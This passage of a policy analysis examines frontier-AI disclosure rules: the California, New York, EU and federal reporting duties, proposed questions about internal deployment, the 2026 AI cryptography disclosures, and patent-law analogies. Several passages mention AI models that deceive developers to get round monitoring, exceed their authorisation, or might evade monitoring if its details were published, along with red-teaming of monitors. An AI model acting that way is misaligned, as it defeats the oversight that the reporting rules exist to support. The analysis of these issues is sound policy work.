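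Developers must report a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to report. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess this risk, so in practice a company's own framework determines how often it has something to report. California also lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule by informing the office in writing, whereas New York's office has to agree.

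Under New York's current guidance, the summary is due within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A model that goes into use on 1 July would first appear in a filing due on 30 October, 121 days later. Had the rule applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff first used on 24 February 2026, the summary would have been due on 30 April, more than three weeks after Anthropic announced the model.

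Only large developers must provide the summaries, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. That threshold suits companies that sell AI, but a well-funded laboratory that trained a frontier model, used it only internally and sold nothing could fall below it and not have to provide a summary. ARI's plan would avoid this by covering any developer of a frontier model that had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

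Unlike California, New York also requires large developers to register. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has opened a registration portal, run by a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. The disclosure statement identifies the developer, its main owners and its contacts, but doesn't list models. Illinois has passed a third law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to The Paypers, its requirements are similar to California's but add independent audits of safety compliance.

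### Gaps in the state laws

Kwon and Casper examined the California and New York laws as they stood in January 2026, and the wording they criticised remains. They object that both laws require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company without defining the word. It could refer to hours of use, number of users or the company's dependence on the results. They treat extensive use as the threshold at which regulation begins, which slightly overstates its role, because it determines only when the internal review is required. The duty to file summaries applies to internal use of any extent, and its weak point is the phrase "any assessment".

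Their complaint about timing is stronger. They imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then tunes it daily and gives it new tools throughout February. By March the system may be far more capable, but the company doesn't have to report before the next quarterly summary if it judges that no single change was substantial. Companies write their own criteria for which changes count as substantial.

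Kwon and Casper also describe a circular problem that is hard to solve. A regulator needs to know about a model's compute, capabilities and use to establish that the law covers it, but cannot demand those facts until it has established coverage. Regulators can learn about a released model from users, researchers and journalists, but they have no such sources for an internal one. Officials can use New York's register to find out which companies to ask, but not which systems to ask about.

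*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, is more favourable to SB 53. It presents the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy, because the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices but gives public bodies means to check their claims. The report considers the law a critical first step, but argues that California still needs a stronger capacity to evaluate models, better information about serious incidents, and an answer to AI that fully automates AI research. This last need supports something like ARI's trigger, since SB 53 requires no filing that tracks the pace of automation.

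### The European rules

Among these rules, only the EU's compute trigger requires a notice about a particular model. Article 52 of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to notify the Commission within two weeks of training compute passing 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. That threshold is a tenth of the American one. Taken alone, the article would alert the Commission to a frontier model before training had finished.

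It is less certain whether the EU AI Act's duty to report binds a developer that never sells its model, because the Act's rules for models refer to "placing on the market". Kwon and Casper argue that the Act can still cover models used only internally. Under the Act, a system is put into service when its developer supplies it for its own use. Recital 97 adds that when a provider builds its own model into a system that it puts into service, the model should count as placed on the market. On their reading, most internal models would qualify, because companies nearly always connect them to tools and other software, making them part of a system.

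Research exemptions complicate this. One covers systems built and used solely for scientific research and development, though Kwon and Casper argue that a system used to speed up commercial model development wouldn't qualify. Another covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer could argue that this last exemption applies, and Kwon and Casper acknowledge that key boundaries remain untested. The Act doesn't cover systems for defence and national security.

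The filings are tied more closely to release than this reading suggests. A developer must submit the detailed Model Report, with evaluation results, when it places a model on the market. For a purely internal model, Kwon and Casper expect officials to receive mainly the company's high-level safety framework and reports of any serious incidents. That is hard to reconcile with Recital 97, under which the Model Report should also be due. Until the Commission or a court settles the point, a developer with a strong internal model has a reasonable argument for filing very little about it.

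### The federal position in the United States

No federal law makes AI developers disclose alarming new capabilities or dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, according to a Reuters explainer that CNA carried on 16 September 2026, so a company that finds either in its own tests may have no clear duty to make it public. General laws do cover some consequences. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all fifty states have rules on breaches of personal data.

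One of several bills introduced in Congress would make companies report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Senators were also considering a duty of care, under which the Commerce Department could seek evidence that developers were taking precautions. All were still proposals in mid-September.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from September 2025, would require developers of advanced systems to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. Its main sanction is a ban on deploying a system without complying, but it defines deployment as letting the system out of the developer's custody, so the ban would not cover a model used only internally. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a powerful internal model for years in breach of the bill,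 and that only a whistleblower or an eventual release would reveal it.

ARI notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation too. ARI's own plan covers more of what happens inside companies than either the state laws or the 2025 bill. Besides the filings on automated research, it would require every developer's safety framework to state the point at which the developer notifies federal authorities of a dangerous capability. The regulator would set minimum standards for those frameworks, so companies could not choose any notification point they liked. ARI would also have the regulator revise the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually define frontier models by capability. The elicitation problem would then also affect which developers the law covers. A federal filing would satisfy a state duty only if it covered the same conduct and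 protected the public at least as well.

### GPT-6.1 Astra as a test

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour and never gave it to customers. Because SB 53's duty to publish a transparency report begins with release, OpenAI owed the public no such report on the model. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra started the duty for that model, but nothing in the statute would have made OpenAI describe the one it had abandoned.

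California's other provisions might have covered GPT-6.1. If OpenAI's staff used the model and the company assessed the catastrophic risk of that use, it had to send a summary to the Office of Emergency Services on whatever schedule applied. On New York's timetable, the summary would have been due by 30 October, about a month after the company abandoned the release.

The incident rule is less likely to trigger a report. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if the behaviour shows materially increased catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. A fault that may be reportable in ordinary use is therefore exempt if the company finds it through such a test. This spares companies from reporting every successful test, but it also means that those that test most carefully may have the least to report.

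The earlier triggers would have worked better. If training the model took more than 10²⁶ operations, a compute rule would have required the developer to report it to a regulator before its faults were known. If staff used the model, a rule tied to internal use would have applied as soon as they started. A capability score might have missed it, because OpenAI's complaint was about the model's behaviour, not its capabilities.

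Reporting duties that begin at release were adequate for customers in this case, because the company withheld the model after testing exposed its flaw. But a model that tends to exceed its authorisation is most dangerous where it has the widest permissions, and for a frontier model that is usually inside the company that built it.

### Whether release deadlines spoil the safety work

Tying disclosure to release may also make the disclosures worse. Launches are rushed and complicated, and many people are waiting on them, so companies will have any required document ready on the day, even if the tests behind it are poor. Safety researchers then spend the weeks before a launch on whatever must be finished by that date. Their colleagues may also come to think that the risk starts at release, although much of it comes from internal use. And if only release requires disclosure, a company has one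 more reason not to release its best model.

Moving the deadline up to the first internal use would probably make the rush worse, because the report would hold up the company's research. Developers would also fight hard against describing unreleased models in public. A fixed reporting schedule avoids both problems. If a company reports every quarter on whatever models it has, no launch depends on the report and researchers can plan their work. Lawmakers could add a rule for models that are much stronger than anything on sale and have been used internally for longer than a set period.

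The drawback is that some reports will arrive after the danger they describe has arisen. Until a report arrives, the regulator has to judge a new model by an older model's results. This is tolerable while progress is gradual and companies keep safeguards strong enough for the models they might train over the next six months or so, but less tolerable when a model can solve a Millennium Prize Problem before its training has finished.

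A release deadline gives developers a stronger incentive to report than a calendar deadline does. A developer that can't sell its model until the report is out will produce the report, whereas a late quarterly filing holds up nothing. Buyers also need to know about the model they are about to use, and developers already publish system cards at launch, which both state laws accept as the transparency report. Testing can go wrong even without a rush to launch. Anthropic found oversights late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release generally.

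California and New York have both kinds of deadline, with a public report due at release and a confidential one due on a fixed schedule. ARI's four-day filing would shorten the wait between quarterly reports but bring back some of the haste. In four business days, a company can tell a regulator that automation has increased sharply and hand over the measurements it already has, but it can't find out what the newly automated research could lead to.

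## What must be reported, and to whom

A developer can meet a deadline with a report that contains almost no information. Neither California's rule on summaries of internal risk nor the EU's Code of Practice lists the facts a developer has to include, though the Code calls for information on how a model has been used. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed list so far, with fifteen questions grouped under capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

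The questions cover any model a developer uses for work that shapes its own AI research or infrastructure, such as writing training data or testing other models, even if customers can use the same model. A released model that helps to build its successor would therefore count, but it would fall outside Stix and colleagues' narrower definition of internal deployment.

### Fifteen questions about internal models

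On capabilities, a developer would explain how its internal models relate to those on sale, such as whether one is a fine-tuned or distilled version of the other, and where the internal models are much stronger, for example at cyberattacks. It would give their scores on a few public tests of AI research and programming, such as RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. It would also report what share of the computing power it uses to run models internally goes to these models.

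Competitors could learn from these answers that a new training run had taken place, long before any release. They might also see that the company had moved computing power to internal research and feel pressure to do the same. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers tell auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay, and that they publish summary figures instead of raw computing hours. Because the tests are expensive to run well, they suggest new scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They concede that the strongest models may soon score too close to the maximum for these tests to be informative. A larger problem is that none of the capability questions cover how hard the testers tried to get high scores, which readers need to know to interpret a low one.

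The usage questions cover which tasks the models do, how long they usually run without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days), and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The answers could reveal a company's working methods to rivals, or embarrass the company if people check very little. The proposed remedy is to publish a general description and give the details to trusted outsiders. Charnock and colleagues admit that a regulator may still object to what it reads, but it has to be able to object to be useful.

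For safety mitigations, the developer would describe its safeguards and how it tried to defeat them. It would also report its models' scores on tests of misalignment and of how easily people can monitor them. A detailed account of the monitoring could help a thief or a misaligned model evade it. Charnock and colleagues therefore separate the training methods that shape a model's behaviour, which developers can mostly publish safely, from the safeguards that catch violations. They would send details of those safeguards to trusted parties through secure channels and publish a redacted version.

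The governance questions cover forbidden uses, rules for staff, the behaviours the company watches for and how it plans to respond, how often it revises its policies, and roughly how many employees have access. Companies may avoid examining their own practices for fear of having to publish the results. Confidential reviews would reduce that fear, but they would also remove some of the pressure that comes from public comparison with a more careful competitor. Charnock and colleagues count that pressure among the benefits of transparency.

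If fifteen questions are too many, they would keep four: which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond, how internal capabilities differ from public ones, what safeguards exist, and how much of the training process humans review. A developer would report after any significant change in its internal use of models, and at least every 90 days. "Significant" has the same weakness as the wording that Kwon and Casper criticised in the state laws, but one suggested definition is any change that invalidates the developer's last safety case. A large jump in capability would then require a full report, while a quarter without significant changes could need only a short confirmation.

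### Answers, arguments and what companies already share

The guide by Maheshwari and colleagues, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that a developer write a report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report should include both facts and an argument that this use is safe. It can generally focus on the most capable or riskiest model, and is meant to meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU in one document. Evidence about insider threats, such as employees who might misuse a model, would go mainly to regulators.

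The two proposals work best together. A developer that only has to argue that its model is safe can choose its own evidence, while officials who receive only a list of answers have to judge the model's safety themselves.

Companies already share much of this information voluntarily. Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents and answered its questions for the Sabotage Risk Report, which covers the risk that Anthropic's models might undermine the company's own work. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found new weaknesses. Later, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment. This is strong evidence that such access is practical, though any of the companies could end it.

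Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) gives that possibility as a reason for legislation. The proposal would require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a system card, and would make it illegal to lie about following the framework. But the system card would not be due until deployment.

### Four audiences

Charnock and colleagues would let developers decide what to publish and what to report privately until the risks are clearer. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue against that kind of discretion. They write about algorithms that make decisions about people, such as job applicants, and warn that a company can use trade secrecy to hide its own bad choices. They would vary disclosure by audience because different people need different facts. However, competitors can read anything disclosed to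 the public.

For a frontier model, the audiences are the public, a regulator, vetted outside experts, and defenders who have to fix a weakness before attackers exploit it. Suppose testers find that a new internal model can write working exploits for unknown flaws in 30 of 50 widely used programs, while the company's best released model could do so for only one. The table shows one way to divide this information among the four audiences.

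| Audience | What it should receive | What the developer should hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders (the maintainers of the 30 programs) | The flaw in their own program, with enough evidence to reproduce it | Flaws in other people's programs |
| Regulator | Scores, number of attempts and cost; who can use the model and under what safeguards; which maintainers know, and since when | Working exploits |
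| Vetted experts | Monitored use of the model, test records and examples of repaired flaws | Model weights and unrepaired flaws |
| The public | The fact that an internal model is far better at finding flaws than any released one, how the company restricts it, and when details will follow | Names of unrepaired programs, prompts and exploits |

The maintainers come first because only they can fix the flaws, and each needs just a small part of the information. The regulator needs the overall picture so that it can notice a maintainer nobody has contacted or a company whose security is too weak for such a model. It doesn't need the exploits, and storing them would make its computers a target. The experts can check whether the figure of 30 in 50 is right. The public statement names no program, so it can be published before the flaws are fixed, and it gives the people who run a hospital's computers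 some warning that many urgent updates are coming.

Companies also need rules for redaction, because unexplained gaps in a public report invite suspicion. SB 53 lets developers cut material from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each cut and the reason for it as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. If the regulator receives the full text at the outset, it can challenge cuts that only spare the company embarrassment.

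### Getting a warning to the people who can act

Under *coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities*, a scheme from 2024, developers would report dual-use capabilities to a government clearing house called the coordinator. These capabilities can do serious harm but may also help with defence. Independent researchers who found them could report them too. The coordinator would pass the important reports to defenders, including an agency in charge of each type of danger, such as hacking or biological weapons, as well as AI companies, cloud-computing providers and others able to help. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the public learns of the capability.

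The idea comes from software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the vendor before publishing it, and the vendor can usually fix it with an update. No single company can counter the threat from a model that helps people design pathogens, because the countermeasures belong to laboratories, health agencies and AI developers that may never have worked together. The coordinator therefore has to know in advance who will act on what. It also needs a precise definition of a reportable capability. Without one, companies that fear punishment for silence may send the coordinator too many trivial reports, while others may report nothing because they aren't sure the law protects what they send.

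### The cryptography discoveries of 2026

AI discoveries in cryptography tested this approach in late 2026. Much of the internet's security relies on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. RSA, an old and widely used encryption method, depends on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a huge number. Elliptic-curve cryptography gives similar protection with shorter keys. A large quantum computer could break both, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has approved "post-quantum" replacements. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

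AI companies made two separate sets of discoveries. One was Anthropic's work on lattices. Using unreleased models, it found a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems much faster than known methods, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses. Twenty-one cryptographers had just formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) to review such claims and advise on disclosure. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that an attack on even the weakest versions of the NIST standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations.

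On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies have not named the affected methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards.

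| Who learned of it | Anthropic's lattice results | The other weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Saw drafts before publication | Heard "promptly"; the companies withhold exact discovery dates |
| Outside cryptographers | Several, from 16 November | The companies have named none |
| Companies with systems to repair | Mostly with the public | Private briefings before a joint warning on 2 December |
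| The public | Full papers on 30 November | A general warning on 2 December, confirmation on 5 December |

On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House cyber office judged that the disclosures posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). White House officials and AI companies repeated that assessment at a meeting the next day (CNA, 2026).

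The outside experts had two weeks to examine the lattice results before publication and could then tell people to continue the move to post-quantum encryption. That was fairly quick compared with an earlier case described in Coin Insider's *CIRG Launch Sparks AI Cryptography Speculation*, in which Anthropic's researchers needed nearly a month to gain confidence in an attack on a weakened cipher that the company's model had developed in about a week.

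The secret did not quite last the two weeks. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by thezvi, includes a timeline showing that Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed, posted a hash of the main paper's title on 29 November. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and anyone can try likely titles until one produces the same code. By the next morning somebody had worked out the title. After the release, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi asked why people like him had been left to reassure owners of cryptocurrency, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Others concluded that Anthropic had frightened people over nothing, but thezvi points out that they were wrong to assume nothing else was going on.

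The details of the more serious weaknesses stayed secret, and the warnings about them were confusing, because an administrator could read on the same day that RSA was suspect and that it was acceptable for now. The NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to find and remove several encryption methods, without describing any of them as broken, and suggested RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a possible stopgap. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that he had been briefed. He singled out RSA and elliptic curves when asked which systems should worry administrators, as Sabin and Olson (2026) report in *Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it*.

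Outsiders began to guess which method was weak. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda took the NSA's wording as a possible reason to abandon certain 256-bit elliptic curves sooner, according to Root.cz's *Cloudflare varuje před RSA a eliptickými křivkami, důkazy o prolomení ale chybí*. The next day, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from one of those curves, P-256. None of this proves which method is weak, but it shows how instructions to defenders can also reveal to attackers where to look. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes an official who added that nobody needed to hoard food.

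The reporting and the first repairs seem to have worked. Anthropic and OpenAI told the government, and eight large technology companies backed the warning after private briefings. The two companies also brought forward their own move to post-quantum encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027. American and British authorities had aimed for the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026).

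Communication with everyone else failed. In the example of the 30 flawed programs, a few maintainers could make the repairs in private, but almost everyone who runs a computer system has to replace weak encryption, so the defenders are largely the public. Before briefing anyone outside government, a coordinator in that position should have a plain statement ready on which systems are safe and which to replace first. The coordinator should also record the date of each discovery so that outsiders can tell whether "promptly" meant a day or two months.

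CIRG asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. This information would fill the gap in Charnock and colleagues' list. Failed attacks provide people choosing replacements with some evidence about which methods are strong, and disclosing them reveals much less than disclosing a successful attack.

### What American law can compel

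A developer could challenge a disclosure law in the United States as a seizure of its property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, which the government may not take for public use without paying for it. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data to sell pesticides. Whether disclosing the data could be a taking depended on the law in force when the company submitted it. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so disclosing that data could be a taking. After 1978, companies knew from the law which data the agency could disclose, so those that submitted data in exchange for permission to sell had no such claim.

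That reasoning supports requiring a report at release more than requiring one on an internal model, because a developer that keeps its model in-house is not asking for permission to sell it. Even permission to sell may not be enough to justify disclosure when the product is already on the market. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies hand over ingredient lists that the state could then publish. Requiring a developer to report that a capability exists should be easier to defend than requiring it to disclose how the capability was built, because the first reveals less of what makes the secret valuable.

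Developers can also object that the government is forcing them to speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertisements, the Supreme Court allowed states to require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of a service, if the requirement reasonably serves a purpose such as preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply that lenient test to a California law requiring pregnancy centres opposed to abortion to advertise state services that included abortion, because the notice was about services the centres didn't provide and the subject was controversial.

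*Zauderer* seems to cover facts such as a test score or the number of employees with access to a model, but it less clearly covers a company's opinion on whether its model could cause a catastrophe. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism. A legislature that wants its law to survive a First Amendment challenge should therefore ask mainly for measurements, and be careful about requiring companies to publish their judgements.

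The AI company xAI raised both objections in a December 2025 lawsuit against another California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued, which left the constitutional questions open.

Fewer of these objections apply to confidential filings. A trade secret keeps its value if the agency protects it, and the company doesn't have to tell its customers anything. But companies can still challenge a requirement to file confidentially. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same appeals court considered another law that required companies to give opinions, this time about their online services' risks to children. It found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, even though the state would have kept the assessments confidential.

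This legal safety leaves the public less informed. Outside researchers can't correct mistakes in filings they can't see, voters can't tell whether officials ignored a warning, and customers and investors can't compare developers. An agency can partly address this by publishing how many filings it received, what kinds of capability they described and how long the developers had known about them, as long as the figures don't identify a company or an unrepaired weakness.

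## What patent law does with inventions kept secret

American patent law encourages inventors to disclose how their inventions work by letting them stop everyone else from making, using or selling those inventions for a limited time, now usually 20 years from the application. Over two centuries, courts have also developed rules for inventors who profited from a secret invention before applying for a patent. These rules set a date from which secrecy counts against the inventor, a grace period, and a penalty for exceeding it, and a disclosure rule for AI needs all three.

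### The bargain

A patent application must describe an invention fully enough for a skilled person in the field to make and use it. The Supreme Court considered the choice between patents and secrecy in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), whose opinions are reproduced by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that an exclusive right is a lot for the government to give, but that it does so because published inventions add to public knowledge and lead to further advances. It grants the right only for inventions that are new, useful and not obvious.

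An inventor can decline these terms, keep a discovery secret and profit from it until someone else works it out. Inventors may be tempted to do both, selling the product while the secret holds and patenting the invention when a competitor gets close. The patentee in *Pennock v. Dialogue* (1829) completed a way of joining sections of hose in 1811 and got his patent in 1818, after selling 13,000 feet of hose. The Supreme Court ruled against him, objecting to an inventor who takes all the profits first and applies only "when the danger of competition should force him to secure the exclusive right". Judge Learned Hand quoted this passage in *Metallizing Engineering Co. v. Kenyon Bearing & Auto Parts Co.* (1946).

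### Profiting from one's own secret

The case before Hand concerned an inventor named Meduna, who had found a way to prepare worn metal surfaces so that sprayed molten metal would stick to them. He applied for a patent on 6 August 1942. The law gave him one year to apply after the first public use of his invention, so the court looked at what he had done before 6 August 1941. By then he was already using the process commercially while keeping it secret. The trial judge upheld the patent on the ground that a secret use is not a public one, and one of Hand's own earlier decisions supported him.

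Hand reversed the judgment and overruled his earlier decision, which he thought had confused two questions. If somebody else used the invention earlier, a court asks what that use taught the public, but if the inventor used it, the court asks whether he exploited it competitively after it was ready for patenting. Hand wrote that an inventor "must content himself with either secrecy, or legal monopoly", so one who exploits his invention in this way for longer than the permitted year loses his right to a patent "regardless of how little the public may have learned about the invention".

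Use mainly for experiment does not count against the inventor. That exception didn't help Meduna, because the trial judge found that his main purpose was commercial. Hand also accepted that an inventor may use an invention privately for more than a year and still patent it, since private use gives no advantage over competitors. But he warned that an inventor can forfeit the right to a patent by concealing an invention for too long, even without using it. Courts deciding which of two inventors came first also treated a long delay as a sign that an inventor had suppressed the invention.

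### Secret sales since the 2011 reform

The America Invents Act of 2011 gave patents to the first inventor to file instead of the first to invent. It also reworded the list of events that defeat a patent if they happen before the application, keeping public use and sale and adding a catch-all for inventions "otherwise available to the public". Companies argued that, because of the catch-all, a sale now counted only if it revealed the invention. Senator Patrick Leahy had said something similar about secret processes during the debate on the bill.

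The Supreme Court's *Helsinn Healthcare S.A. v. Teva Pharmaceuticals USA, Inc.* (2019) concerned a drug for nausea caused by chemotherapy. Helsinn, its maker, had granted another company the right to sell a 0.25 mg dose in the United States, on condition that the company kept the details confidential. The public knew about the agreements but not about the dose. Helsinn first applied for a patent nearly two years later, in January 2003. When Teva wanted to sell a generic version, Helsinn sued, and Teva argued that the dose had been on sale too early for a valid patent. The justices unanimously held that a sale can put an invention "on sale" even if the buyer must keep the invention confidential. Courts had read the phrase that way before 2011, and the justices presumed that Congress kept the meaning when it reused the phrase that year.

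In *Celanese International Corporation v. International Trade Commission*, Judge Reyna (2024) applied the same reasoning to secret processes. Celanese used a secret process in Europe to make an artificial sweetener, Ace-K, and sold the sweetener in the United States more than a year before its patents' filing date of 21 September 2016. When Celanese accused a competitor, Anhui Jinhe, of importing sweetener made by the patented process, the commission, a federal trade agency, found the disputed patent claims invalid, and Reyna's court agreed. Buyers of the sweetener had learned nothing about how Celanese made it, but Celanese had still profited from the process.

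The reform kept the one-year grace period, so an inventor's own disclosure doesn't count against an application filed within a year of it. Congress had allowed two years in 1839 and later cut the period to one. Celanese pointed out that the current text covers "disclosures", a word that is hard to apply to a sale that discloses nothing. Reyna declined to interpret the provision because Celanese's sales fell outside the year anyway.

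### Somebody else's secret

Courts treat another person's secret use differently. In *W.L. Gore & Associates, Inc. v. Garlock, Inc*, Chief Judge Markey (1983) dealt with the discovery by Gore's vice president that stretching Teflon tape very quickly at high heat made it soft and strong instead of breaking it. Gore applied for a patent on 21 May 1970. But according to Study Buddy Pro's *W.L. Gore & Associates v. Garlock, Inc*, a man named Cropper had built a machine in New Zealand in 1966 that produced stretched tape, and had sold it to a company called Budd under a secrecy agreement.

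Gore would have lost the right to a patent if it had profited from its own process that early, but the secret use by Cropper and Budd did not prevent Gore from getting one. Patents4Life's *BASF Corp. v SNF Holding Co* quotes the principle courts have taken from the case, that patent law favours a later inventor who shares knowledge over an earlier one who conceals it.

Judge Lourie (2020) followed the distinction between inventors and third parties in *BASF Corp. v. SNF Holding Co*, where SNF argued that BASF could not patent a process for making polymers because another company had already used it. Noonan (2020) reports that the court called it "simply wrong" to think that a third party's profitable use of a secret process automatically blocks another inventor's patent. The law firm Knobbe Martens' *BASF Corporation v. SNF Holding Company* explains that the third party's sales may still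 block the patent if the product itself embodies the essential features of the process. Lourie was applying the law from before 2011, but Reyna relied on the same distinction in 2024.

A company that keeps its process secret therefore risks infringing a patent that somebody else later obtains. Section 273 of the Patent Act gives it a defence if it used the process commercially in the United States, in good faith, at least a year before the other inventor filed. Internal commercial use counts. Perritt (2025), in *Blocking the Sword of Damocles*, gives the example of a fictional researcher who has a secret method for stopping AI systems from making factual errors, then receives a letter from a rival who has patented it. The defence would protect the researcher only if he had used his method commercially, and it would cover only what he had used, not every variation on it. Thomas (2025), in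 *The Scope of the Prior Art*, calls the defence moribund and wants to revive it.

The Patent Office also keeps applications secret, generally until 18 months after filing, with exceptions such as for applicants who promise not to seek patents abroad. Thomas puts the combined time that the office withholds applications at more than a million years for every calendar year. He complains that this hides technical information when it would be most valuable, and that rivals waste money on research someone else has already done.

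### A firm that waits three years

Suppose a chemical firm starts selling goods made by a new secret process on 1 January 2023 and applies for a patent on the process on 1 January 2026. A rival independently invents the same process in early 2025 and applies for a patent on 1 June 2025. The table assumes that the grace period covers secret sales, a question Reyna left open.

| Date | What happens | Consequence |
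|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2023 | The firm sells its first goods made by the process | Its year of grace begins |
| 1 January 2024 | The year runs out | The firm can no longer get a valid patent |
| 1 June 2025 | The rival applies | The firm has a defence if its commercial use began by 1 June 2024 |
| 1 January 2026 | The firm applies | It is two years too late |
| 1 December 2026 | The Patent Office publishes the rival's application | The process is no longer secret |

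The firm can't get a patent because of its own sales, and the rival's earlier filing would also be enough to prevent it. The firm's three years of secret use don't stop the rival from getting one. The firm can keep using its process because it started well over a year before the rival applied, but it can't stop anyone else from using the process. If the firm had started on 1 September 2024 instead, the rival could have sued it for infringement, and the firm would have had no defence.

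But if the firm had never applied and no rival had appeared, it could have gone on profiting from the process indefinitely.

### The trade secret as an alternative

Harshaw Chemical, a division of Kewanee Oil, began research into crystals for detecting radiation in 1949. At the time, it could grow them to less than two inches across. By 1966, after spending more than $1 million, it could grow a 17-inch crystal, which nobody had done before. It kept its methods secret. Some of its employees then formed or joined Bicron, a competitor founded in August 1969, which had grown a 17-inch crystal by April 1970. Harshaw sued, and the trial court forbade the former employees to use or disclose 20 of the 40 trade secrets Harshaw claimed.

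An appeals court reversed that decision. Harshaw had lost the right to patent its methods by using them commercially for more than a year, and the appeals court thought that Ohio's trade secret law therefore could not protect them either. The Supreme Court disagreed and restored the protection, so Harshaw could still stop its former employees from using the secrets.

Burger called the possibility that an inventor would rely on secrecy when a patent was available "remote indeed". He compared a patent to a barrier and a trade secret to a sieve, because trade secret law lets competitors discover the secret independently or work it out from the product. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result but not with that prediction. He thought that protection without a time limit could be worth more than a patent, which then lasted 17 years, to an inventor who meant to use the invention himself.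 Justice William Douglas, who dissented, complained that Harshaw had obtained a permanent injunction without disclosing anything. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 later gave owners of trade secrets another advantage by letting them bring civil claims for misappropriation in federal court, as IPWatchdog's *Back When the Supreme Court Got It Right On IP* (2024) recounts.

Frontier AI fits Marshall's description better than Burger's. A competitor can buy a crystal and cut it open, but customers usually reach a model over the internet while its weights stay on the developer's computers. Distillation can copy some of the model's abilities without revealing how the developer trained it. A patent on a training method would be hard to enforce because an infringer would use the method privately, and the method might well be obsolete before the Patent Office published the application. Some of what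 a company knows, such as which approaches failed, may not be patentable. Secrets are most likely to leak through employees who leave for a competitor, which trade secret law covers.

Burger had another reason not to worry about secrecy. He wrote that several people usually make the same discovery at about the same time, so a secret seldom delays progress for long. Anthropic's and OpenAI's separate discoveries of weaknesses in cryptography fit that pattern. He added that once a secret invention is in public use, competitors learn that a solution exists and may try harder to find it. But when a company uses a model only internally, competitors have no product to learn from. A competitor that does catch up can also keep the capability secret, leaving the public uninformed.

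### A clock that starts with profit

A disclosure clock like the one in patent law would start when a developer began to profit from a capability, whether or not it released the model, so it would cover cases that the Californian and New York rules on release leave out. In *Celanese*, selling the product of a secret process was enough to start the clock. Similarly, a developer that sold drug designs produced by a model it kept to itself would start the clock with its first sale. After *Helsinn*, a confidential contract with one customer would also be enough.

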